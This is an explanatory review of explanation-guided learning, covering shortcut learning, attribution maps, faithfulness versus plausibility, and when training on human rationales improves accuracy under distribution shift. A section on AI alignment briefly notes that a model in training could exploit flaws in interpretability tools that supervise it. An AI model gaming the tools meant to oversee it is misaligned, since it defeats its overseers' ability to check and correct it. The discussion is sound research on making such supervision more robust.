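# Explanation-guided learning for generalisation: when training on explanations helps classifiers on shifted data

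## Shortcuts, attribution maps and training on explanations

Explanation-guided learning is a group of methods for training classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or film reviews into categories. Ordinary training labels each example only with its correct category. Explanation-guided learning also marks the evidence for that category, such as which pixels show an animal or which words make a review favourable. Some researchers use it to get models whose reasoning people can check, others to reduce errors when the data change, and many expect one benefit to lead to the other.

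### How a classifier picks up a shortcut

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each class. To train it, a developer gathers examples with known labels and chooses a loss, a function whose value grows as the network's output gets worse. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class: a probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs about 0.1, and one of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training looks for the network $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples,

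$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{pred}}(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and it does so in small steps. The computer works out how the loss would change with each parameter, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

This formula does not specify which part of $x$ the answer should depend on. The model can therefore use any feature that lowers the loss, including a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position, so it easily classified new pictures with the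 same arrangement but dropped to random guessing once position no longer predicted the label. A person would have used shape, but shape, position and the number of white pixels all sort the training pictures correctly, so those pictures give no reason to prefer shape.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Mount Sinai had pneumonia labels on 34.2% of its X-rays, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so the hospital is a strong clue to the label. A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two sites. Zech and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above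 a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. Its AUCs on Mount Sinai alone (0.805) and the NIH alone (0.733) are at least as informative, because identifying the hospital can't help when all the images come from the same one. The sites also differed in other ways, including their labelling rules, so Zech and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.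 The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset has only 39 pneumonia cases, but the direction of the change is clear.

Part of the cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different makers, and a network distinguished the two departments without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. Training methods that mark regions as irrelevant are limited because they can exclude a token but not the way a scanner renders the whole chest.

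### Three kinds of shift

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source, and the difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. The categories of shift and their names vary between papers.

In one kind of distribution shift, a shortcut correlation in the training data no longer holds in the test data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines this by splitting the input into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. For a given label $y$, the core features have the same distribution in training and test data, $p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y)$, but the spurious features do not. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness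 across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, use a toy example in which every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the test shapes come in any colour.

The test data can also come from a new domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps. The model is trained on photographs from some cameras and tested on photographs from others, where the scenery is new. The usual score is average accuracy over the new domains.

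In other cases, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions. On satellite images in the same collection, a land-use classifier was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its average accuracy depends heavily on the mix of regions. For such cases, Koh and colleagues report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

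These kinds overlap. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the example of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs. Very few of the blond people are men, and models typically learn to use "man" as a cue that hair is not blond. If the groups are the combinations of label and shortcut value (blond men, blond women and so on), raising the share of blond men is enough to make the shortcut fail. Shortcut problems are therefore often scored by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the model does worst.

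It is not settled whether a method that helps with one kind of shift will help with another. Jeon and colleagues trained more than 100,000 models with 26 algorithms and found that a method which helped with one kind tended to help with the rest. But they created all but three of their 168 pairs of training and test sets by resampling datasets according to labelled attributes such as colour or gender. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial changes did not transfer to real ones. Success on coloured squares is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on images from new cameras.

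### Two attribution maps

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's prediction. Two kinds of attribution map are prominent in explanation-guided learning for images.

For the input gradient, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model simple enough to read. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixels of image $I$, $S_c(I) = w^{T} I + b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum. Close to one particular image $I_0$, though, a weighted sum approximates it, with the weights

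$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

These derivatives are the input gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes them, much as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. A pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

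Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, passes the picture through layers of filters. Each filter $k$ in a layer produces a grid of activations $A^k$, often called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers, where channels respond to things like object parts and the grid still preserves their position. The first step is to find out how much each channel matters to class $c$. Take the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of the channel, and average over all $Z$ cells:

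$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Then multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids up, and replace negative values with zero, which is all that the function ReLU does:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, include the ReLU because they want only evidence in favour of the class, and negative cells probably belong to some other object. Suppose the class is "cow", and the channels for horns, grass and water have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. A cell with horn activation 4 scores 2, and a cell with grass activation 5 scores 1. A cell with only water would score below zero, so the ReLU sets it to 0. The map is bright over the cow and half as bright over the pasture. This is a warning, because networks that rely on grass fail when the cow stands on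 a beach. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide.

Both maps consist of derivatives, sums and simple cut-offs, so a computer can differentiate them with respect to the network's parameters. This makes it possible to train the maps themselves.

### From highlighted phrases to a second loss term

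The idea of teaching classifiers with evidence predates both maps. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that would persuade someone to see or skip the film. For each of these phrases, called rationales, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be more confident, by a set margin, about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, adding rationales raised accuracy on 200 held-back reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Rationales for only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators. Zaidan and colleagues wanted to reduce the annotation effort needed for learning. The gain was in in-distribution accuracy, since the held-back reviews came from the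 same collection.

Ten years later, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added human rationales to a neural network's loss through a term that penalises the input gradient wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant. One of their tests, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to images of handwritten digits. The square's shade identifies the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. The same network that reached 96% accuracy on test digits without squares reached only 55% with them. Penalising gradients on the squares restored accuracy to the level for plain digits. This is close to a best case, because the experimenters had placed the squares themselves and could mark them perfectly. Their definition of a model that is right for the right reasons has two requirements, that its rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts'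 knowledge".

Later work generalised the recipe to

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{exp}}(E(x), R).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the model's explanation for input $x$, usually an attribution map, and $R$ is the human rationale, which for images is a mask over the region that justifies the label. $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far the two disagree. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance between a Grad-CAM map and a mask, such as the sum of absolute differences. *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), adds a third term, which needs no rationale, for general properties such as sparseness. Some methods use no map and instead use the rationale to alter the training inputs, for example by hiding the background. $L_{\text{exp}}$ is then an ordinary loss on the altered input.

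The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to agreement with the rationale relative to correct prediction. At zero, training is ordinary. When $\lambda$ is very large, the prediction loss has little effect, and the classifiers of Ross and colleagues then did no better than chance. Developers normally choose such a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-back data. This fails here because held-back data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so classifiers that use it score well. Ross and colleagues advise raising $\lambda$ until the two loss terms are about equal in size, and in their experiment an error of a factor of ten made little difference. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tried five values from 0.05 to 1 against a baseline of zero, and for their main results kept whichever did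 best on test data with the shortcut scrambled. This selects the best result for each method, but a developer without shifted data could not do the same.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well it agrees with the human rationale. A simple measure is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well the explanation reflects what the prediction depends on. Gao and colleagues describe two common tests of it. Comprehensiveness deletes the parts that the explanation ranks as important and measures how far the predicted probability drops, which should be a lot. Sufficiency keeps only those parts and measures the same drop, which should be small. Both tests run the model on damaged inputs, so the results depend partly on how the parts are removed.

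Reliance concerns the model rather than its explanation: how much predictions depend on a given kind of evidence. To measure it, show the model that evidence alone, or take it away. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and, in one version, put a coloured square in the upper left corner whose colour matched the type of garment in up to 95% of the training images. They then computed

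$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}},$$

the accuracy on images with nothing but the garment minus the accuracy on images with nothing but the square. A positive value means that the garment carries more of the prediction.

Three imaginary classifiers for these pictures show that a plausible map, a faithful map and reliance on the intended evidence can each occur without the other two. The first classifier predicts from the coloured square, and its map is bright on the square. The map is faithful but not plausible, and the classifier relies on the wrong evidence. The second also predicts from the square, but guided training has moved its map onto the garment. This makes the map plausible but not faithful, and the classifier still relies on the wrong evidence. The third predicts from the garment and ignores the square, as intended, but its map is speckle spread over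 the whole picture, which is neither plausible nor faithful.

Real classifiers are rarely this clear-cut, but Dembinsky and colleagues did find reliance and faithfulness moving in opposite directions. When the background was the shortcut and matched the garment 95% of the time, extra training on garment-only pictures raised both $\Phi$ and accuracy on shifted data, but lowered the faithfulness score for all six explanation methods they tried. Terminology also varies between papers. Gao and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with a medical model whose explanations match the diagnostic reasoning of human experts, which is plausibility by the definitions above.

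## Two goals: readable reasoning and better generalisation

Researchers who train classifiers on explanations have two main goals. The first is readable reasoning, which means that a person can see from the explanation of a prediction what the prediction depended on. The second is better generalisation, which means that the classifier is still right when the data change. An experiment can achieve one goal without achieving the other.

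In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) changed a network's explanations without improving its accuracy. They used ISIC19, a collection of skin lesion images in which coloured patches act as a shortcut. An ordinary network classified 88.4% of the test images correctly, and none of the six guided methods did better. But penalising Grad-CAM responses on the patch during training cut the wrong-reason score, which measures how strongly the explanation map responds to the patch, from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues counted this as evidence that the methods are useful, though it would not have helped a clinic that wanted fewer wrong diagnoses.

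### What counts as success

To assess readable reasoning, researchers evaluate the explanation itself. Plausibility scores compare the explanation map with the human rationale, often by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks. In user studies of the kind that Gao and colleagues describe, people rate how likely the highlighted features are to lead to the right label. High ratings mean that people find the explanation sensible, but a map that has little to do with the model's computation could also be rated highly. To check for this, comprehensiveness tests run the model without the highlighted parts, and sufficiency tests run it on those parts alone.

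These scores can disagree. Gao and colleagues trained networks on 100 photographs to recognise whether a face has glasses. GRADIA, a method that trains networks to bring their Grad-CAM maps closer to human masks, raised IoU from 0.134 to 0.375 and comprehensiveness from 0.302 to 0.368. Sufficiency, where lower is better, got worse, from 0.163 to 0.262. Accuracy barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.0%. Large maps also have an advantage on sufficiency, because a map that highlights the whole picture removes nothing and so scores a perfect zero. On a task of finding prohibited items in X-ray images, a network with no guidance had the best sufficiency score. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the size of its maps, which were on average 84% larger than those of one guided method and 33% larger than those of another.

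What replaces a deleted pixel also matters. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) deleted the highest-ranked pixels from handwritten digits and tracked the fall in accuracy. The accuracy curve differed depending on whether they filled the gaps with the black background, filled them with the average pixel value, or retrained the network on the damaged images. They concluded that such tests may be unreliable unless the researcher knows what an uninformative pixel looks like, which was not known for their other image datasets.

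When the goal is better generalisation, researchers measure accuracy on shifted data, either as an average over new domains or as worst-group accuracy, and compare it with that of the same network after ordinary training. A classifier succeeds if it stays accurate, however noisy or tidy its explanation map is. Someone who wants readable reasoning would see a small loss of in-distribution accuracy as a drawback, but someone who wants generalisation might accept it readily, since part of the ordinary model's score may have come from a shortcut.

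The choice of $\lambda$, the weight on the explanation loss, depends on the goal. For readable reasoning, a developer can raise $\lambda$ while explanation scores improve on held-out data from the training source, and stop when accuracy starts to fall. Ismail and colleagues hardly needed to search, because $\lambda = 1$ worked well in all their experiments. For generalisation, the developer needs shifted data or a rule of thumb, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut also scores well on data from the training source. There is no reason to expect the two procedures to give the same value.

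### Which papers pursue which goal

Ismail and colleagues aim to improve interpretability while preserving predictive performance. Their method trains the network to give the same output when the input features with the smallest gradients are hidden, and it uses no human rationales. For text, they evaluated it with ERASER, a benchmark that scores explanations for both agreement with human rationales and faithfulness, but they used only the faithfulness scores.

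Ismail and colleagues designed this training procedure to clean up saliency maps. A year later, *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) used it to try to improve accuracy under shift. Medical imaging systems can fail on data from new hospitals, and the hypothesis was that saliency guided training would filter out irrelevant features that contribute to those failures.

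In language research, where the technique is usually called explanation regularisation, generalisation tends to be the main goal. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents the technique as a way to improve out-of-distribution generalisation by aligning the model's rationales with human ones. The abstract of ER-Test (2022), a protocol for testing such models on unfamiliar text, gives generalisation as the aim and criticises earlier work for measuring it mostly in-distribution.

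Other papers define the field by interpretability but also aim for generalisation. Hong and colleagues define explanation-guided learning as a way to make models more interpretable, then claim that their method, ALIGN, improves both interpretability and generalisation. They measured interpretability by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and generalisation by accuracy on new image domains. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, define the field by explainability, but they choose $\lambda$ by prediction error and test whether networks that predict numbers, not classes, stay accurate outside their training range.

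Gao and colleagues aim to improve task performance and interpretability together. They observe that most existing work evaluates explanation quality separately from task performance and doesn't explore how the two are connected. Their own comparison doesn't show how they are connected on shifted data, because each test set comes from the same dataset as its training set. In papers like this one, "generalisability" often means accuracy on new examples of the same kind, which a shortcut can improve.

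### How survey authors divide the field

Survey authors mostly sort methods by how they work. Gao and colleagues first separate methods that guide one explanation of the whole model from methods that guide a separate explanation for each example. Within each group, they distinguish methods that compare explanations with annotations from methods that only enforce a general property, such as sparseness. In the group that guides explanations of individual examples, they add a third type, which uses explanations to make extra training data.

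Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations*, sort methods by whether the explanation serves as an input to the model, a target the model learns to produce, or a source of a prior, which is a preference for some models over others. Penalising gradients outside a mask belongs to the last group. Hase and Bansal treat a better model as the shared purpose of all three and ask when explanations help achieve it. On a synthetic task, retrieving explanations of past examples and adding them to the input gave accuracy above 95%, against less than 65% without explanations. The same approach brought no improvement on three existing text datasets. They raise the possibility that a large language model may already have the information an explanation would add, or be able to infer it.

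Friedrich and colleagues group methods by the steps of a loop in which a person corrects a model: selecting examples, explaining the predictions, obtaining corrections and revising the model. In *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) group methods by "algorithmic goal", but their goals are learning a new model, editing an existing one and debugging a faulty one, and debugging could serve either readable reasoning or generalisation.

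The closest survey for text is *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022). It mainly divides papers by explanation type and training mechanism, but a table of 29 papers also records the reported effects on out-of-domain performance, efficiency, bias and the model's own explanations, so a reader could regroup the papers by outcome. Efficiency, meaning better models from the same human effort, is the oldest of these motives and doesn't fit neatly under either of the two goals.

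*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) is the one clear precedent for this split. It divides work that uses explanations to improve models into "enhanced interpretability" and "better generalization", and according to the survey, explanation-guided learning can serve one or both. However, the survey itself groups methods by how they represent concepts, rather than by goal. The distinction is therefore not new, but it is not an established way to organise this literature.

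### From a better map to better accuracy

Many researchers expect readable reasoning to bring generalisation with it. Gao and colleagues state the assumption behind training on annotated examples: the model learns to focus on the right features, which will "consequently lead to better generalizability to unseen instances". For shifted data, the argument needs four premises:

1. The map is faithful, and remains faithful while training changes it.
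2. The human rationale marks evidence that predicts the label in the same way in the new data.
3. Moving the map towards the rationale makes the model use that evidence in place of the shortcut.
4. A model that uses that evidence stays accurate when the data shift.

Even a simple map like the input gradient can be unfaithful. Suppose that a network's score for a class depends on the brightness $s$ of a decoy square through the expression $10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - 50s)$. The score is 10 at full brightness ($s = 1$) and 0 when the square is removed ($s = 0$), so the prediction depends heavily on the square. But at full brightness a small change in $s$ has no effect, because the expression inside the ReLU is far below zero. The gradient is therefore zero, the map is blank over the square, and a penalty on that gradient does nothing to reduce the network's dependence on the square. Grad-CAM has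 a different weakness, which is that each cell in a late layer depends on a much wider area of the picture than the patch it covers on the map. A bright cell over the animal may therefore carry information from the scenery around it.

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same network. Friedrich and colleagues penalised input gradients on Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with misleading grey squares. The wrong-reason score fell from 23.1% to zero when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Test accuracy reached 98.8%, the same as for a network trained on images without the squares, so LIME probably overstated how much the network still relied on them. Without the accuracy figure, a developer would have had no good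 way to tell which score to trust.

Whether the premise about the rationale holds depends on the annotators and the task. Gao and colleagues warn that people miss important parts of an object or draw the boundary too loosely. Hartmann and Sonntag cite findings that human highlights are not always sufficient for a prediction, and an argument that people can often label an example correctly without being able to explain the label. Even an accurate mask can contain a shortcut, such as the scanner's traces in a chest X-ray. Some target explanations have a firmer basis. Dembinsky and colleagues mention work by Talies and colleagues that derives the target from the stress field around a crack tip, so physics rather than an annotator's judgement determines which evidence matters.

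Even if the map is faithful and the mask is right, the model may not use the evidence that the annotator had in mind, because a map shows where the evidence is but not which property of it the model uses. A classifier that recognises cows by the colour of their hide and one that recognises them by shape can both have maps that cover the cow. A model penalised for using marked shortcuts can also switch to an unmarked one. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in ISIC19, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some images, a possible shortcut that they hadn't known about. Guidance also acts only on the training examples, so maps that match the masks on those examples may not match them on images from a new source.

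The theory of Hong and colleagues starts from the last premise, that a model using the intended evidence stays accurate. They split each image into an object part and a background part, $x^{(obj)}$ and $x^{(bg)}$, and compare an ordinary model with a perfectly guided one, whose output barely responds to the background. They assume that the label depends on the object in the same way in both domains, so that $P(y \mid x^{(obj)})$ does not change. Both conditions are reasonable for a thought experiment, but accepting them concedes most of what is in dispute. The theory describes what would follow if a model ignored the background, and gives no reason to think that training on maps produces such a model. The assumption about the object can also fail. An animal photographed at night by a new camera may look quite different from the same species in the training pictures, and ignoring the background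 does not remove that difference. Ignoring the background can even reduce accuracy where the background remains informative.

In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, one group of researchers found that random cues improved accuracy about as much as human ones. A gain on shifted data is therefore weak evidence that the model now reasons as the annotators do. Some methods also depend on fewer assumptions. A developer who uses the mask to hide the background in training images needs the mask to be right and the object to be stable, but doesn't need a faithful map.

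### The value of readable reasoning without an accuracy gain

Readable reasoning has uses that do not depend on generalisation. Teso and colleagues describe three: understanding, control and trust calibration, which means trusting a model about as much as it deserves. Their example of the first two is EluciDebug, a program for sorting email. It shows users which words it treats as signs of a work or personal message and how much each word counts, and users can raise or lower these weights. According to Teso and colleagues, this helped people understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly. Users got these benefits without anyone measuring the program's accuracy on a new population of emails.

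Explanations are also useful for audits. Some of the work that Gao and colleagues review uses a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another crime to examine how models treat race. High accuracy, even in another state, would not answer that question. People also need reasons to contest a decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of a recorded debt, an applicant who learns this can show that the debt was paid. Knowing only that the model is right 95% of the time would give the applicant nothing to dispute. Explanation maps also helped Friedrich and colleagues find the dark corners on the skin images after accuracy had failed to improve.

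All of these uses need explanations that are faithful, whether or not they are plausible. This is a problem for methods that train maps to match human rationales. If a loan model relies on an applicant's postcode, an auditor needs to see the postcode highlighted, even though a human expert would never have marked it. If training removes the highlight but the model still relies on the postcode, the audit is worse than it would have been without guidance. Auditors can partly protect themselves by using an explanation method that the training did not target, but Friedrich and colleagues' results with LIME show that its explanations can also be wrong.

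*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) offers a stricter standard for all such claims. It counts interpretability work as actionable if the insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal other than interpretability itself, such as better-calibrated trust, improved safety or better performance. A rise in comprehensiveness or IoU is only a step towards meeting this standard. The relevant experiment would give auditors the guided model's explanations and count how many more faults they catch. The usual faithfulness scores and ratings of how sensible a map looks cannot replace that experiment.

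### Training on explanations as practice for AI alignment

A different case for this research comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Quintin, who writes paper roundups on the discussion site Alignment Forum, points out that many alignment proposals use interpretability tools to steer a model's training at some stage. The proposals usually assume mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a network. When Quintin wrote, mechanistic tools could not supervise a whole training run, but cruder tools such as attribution maps could.

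Quintin expects many alignment researchers to object that attribution maps are too crude to supervise an AI's training, and does not dispute it. But experiments with them are possible now, and Quintin argues that they would teach researchers practical things, such as how to measure what an intervention changed in the model and which procedures help people supervise training at scale. Future mechanistic tools will probably be imperfect too, and a model in training could exploit their flaws in the same way. On this view, even a failed attempt to guide a classifier is useful if it shows how the failure happened. Quintin's case depends on at least some of these lessons carrying over from image classifiers to much larger systems, and how far they will is an open question.

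After reviewing the literature, Quintin came to favour training the model to fit its explanation method as well, rather than only looking for a method that is correct whatever the model's parameters are. For example, training could require that changes to low-scoring parts of the input have little effect on the output. Most of the papers in the review did not do this, and their gains on realistic tasks were usually small. Such training would not guarantee a faithful map, but it could rule out many clearly wrong ones. It aims to secure the first premise, that the map is faithful, before relying on the others.

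Quintin also proposed a way to test explanation methods. Researchers would choose a task for which annotators have marked every feature that could be used to solve it. They would then penalise the model for relying on any of those features, raising the penalty until the explanation map shows almost no importance on them. If the map captures everything the model depends on, accuracy has to collapse. Any accuracy that survives must come from information the map missed, so the best explanation methods are those that reduce accuracy the most. The test requires complete marking, which is feasible for decoy squares but much harder for photographs. A collapse would also need careful interpretation, because a very large penalty can ruin training by itself.

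## Why limiting the evidence can help when the data shift

The last premise in the argument that better maps lead to better accuracy was that a model using the intended evidence stays accurate when the data shift. But even if guidance works perfectly and the classifier ignores everything the annotator ruled out, its accuracy on shifted data may go up or down, depending on how good the remaining evidence is and how much worse the excluded evidence has become.

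### A classifier with two features

An example task has two equally common labels and two yes-or-no features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in both training and test data. The shortcut agrees 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time at test. For a given label, the two features are independent.

The best classifier for the training data weights each feature by its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right:

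$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39 \ \text{(core)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \ \text{(shortcut)}.$$

The shortcut has the larger weight, so the classifier follows it even when the features disagree. It therefore scores 95% in training and 50% at test. A classifier without access to the shortcut scores 80% on both, so the restriction lowers accuracy by 15 points in-distribution and raises it by 30 points out of distribution.

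If the shortcut agrees with the label a fraction $q$ of the time at test, the unrestricted classifier scores $q$ and the restricted one still scores 80%, so the restriction helps only if $q$ is below 80%. A shortcut that weakens from 95% to 85% is still better evidence than the core feature, and removing it would lower accuracy on the shifted data by 5 points. If the shortcut reverses and agrees only 5% of the time, removing it raises accuracy by 75 points. Training data from a single source provide no information about $q$.

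The effect of removing the shortcut also depends on how often it agreed with the label in training. If it had agreed only 70% of the time, its weight would have been 0.85, and the best classifier would have followed the core feature whenever the two features disagreed. Removing the shortcut would then have changed none of the classifier's answers.

### Whether real shifts pass the break-even point

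Research on restricting models without explanations offers some evidence. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared ordinary training with domain generalisation methods, which try to learn patterns that hold across several training sources. On clinical data with artificial shortcuts, these methods did significantly better than ordinary training only when the shortcut was extremely strong. Ordinary training then scored below chance on test data with the shortcut reversed, but the domain generalisation methods still did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut. They had to infer what to ignore from the training data, whereas a good human mask would have specified it.

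Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks on tables of personal data and hand-picked the features that clearly influence each outcome. For predicting diabetes, these features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status, and the shift was between racial groups. In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature were more accurate than models using only the causal ones, both in-distribution and out of distribution. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy under the shift.

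High blood pressure, for example, is an effect of diabetes rather than a cause, but it remains a useful sign of the disease in a new population. Adding such effects to the causal features improved accuracy on the new domains. The restriction to causal features was also much stricter than a typical image mask, keeping only 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital. The result is therefore stronger evidence against discarding features merely because they are indirect signs of a disease than against discarding a coloured patch that has nothing to do with it.

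A developer with a few labelled examples from the new domain doesn't have to guess which side of the break-even point they are on. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for linear regression. In one example, a skin cancer model can use two causes of the disease and two symptoms. The first symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone, while the second may or may not change. Using only the causes is safe, but it discards useful information if the second symptom turns out to be stable.

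The developer can use the plentiful old data to train one model for each plausible set of stable features, then use the new labels to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues show that any procedure needs at least on the order of $\log M / \Delta$ new labels to reliably match the best of $M$ candidate models, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error on the new domain between the best model and its nearest rival. Large shifts produce large gaps, so a few labels may be enough in the cases where a restriction matters most.

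### From insensitivity to a bound on the error

Hong and colleagues reach similar conclusions for images in their theory for ALIGN, which learns its own masks. The theory has four lemmas about models that respond to the background to different degrees. According to the first, changing the background behind an object affects the output of a model that ignores backgrounds less than that of a model that uses them, which is little more than a definition of ignoring the background.

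The second lemma is meant to turn this insensitivity into a bound on the change in mean squared error between the source domain $S$ and the target domain $T$. Labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the probability of each label given the object, $P(y \mid x^{(obj)})$, is the same in both domains. If the average of $y^2$ is also the same, the lemma as printed is

$$|\text{MSE}_T - \text{MSE}_S| \le 4\,\big|\mathbb{E}_T[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_S[f(x)]\big|.$$

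The two-feature example is a counterexample. Code the labels as −1 and 1, and let $f$ return the shortcut. Both answers are equally common in both domains, so the average output is zero in each and the bound is zero. But each wrong answer has a squared error of $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$, so when the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 50%, the mean squared error rises from 0.2 to 2.0. Hong and colleagues wrongly assume in their proof that the average of $y f(x)$ can change no more than the average of $f(x)$.

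A small repair rescues the idea. Pair each source image with a target image that has the same object and the same label, and average the change in output over the pairs:

$$|\text{MSE}_T - \text{MSE}_S| \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x_T) - f(x_S)\big|.$$

This holds because the difference between two squared errors factors into $(f(x_T)-f(x_S))(f(x_T)+f(x_S)-2y)$, and the second factor is at most 4 in absolute value. In the example, the pairing can be arranged so that the shortcut flips in 45% of pairs. Each flip changes the output by 2, so the average change is 0.9 and the bound is 3.6, twice the true increase of 1.8. For a classifier that uses only the core feature, the bound and the increase are both zero. Such a pairing requires each combination of object and label to be equally common in both domains, a stronger condition than the lemma's.

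Even the repaired bound limits only the *change* in error, so a more stable classifier can still have a higher error. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no change in error but is right only half the time. If the shortcut still agrees with the label 90% of the time at test, a classifier that returns the shortcut has a squared error of 0.4, up from 0.2, while one that returns the core feature stays at 0.8.

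The third lemma gives a similar result for cross-entropy. If no predicted probability changes by more than $\epsilon$, the loss changes by at most $C\epsilon$, where $C$ is one divided by the smallest probability the model assigns. If the model's probabilities never fall below 0.05, $C$ is at most 20. But when a model is almost certain of a prediction, it assigns probabilities close to zero to the other classes, so $C$ is huge and the guarantee is of little use.

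The fourth lemma compares the in-distribution error of the best possible predictor that uses the whole object with that of the best possible predictor that uses only part of it. The whole-object predictor is never worse, and it is strictly better if the missing part contains relevant information that the rest does not. Hong and colleagues use this to argue that masks must cover the whole object.

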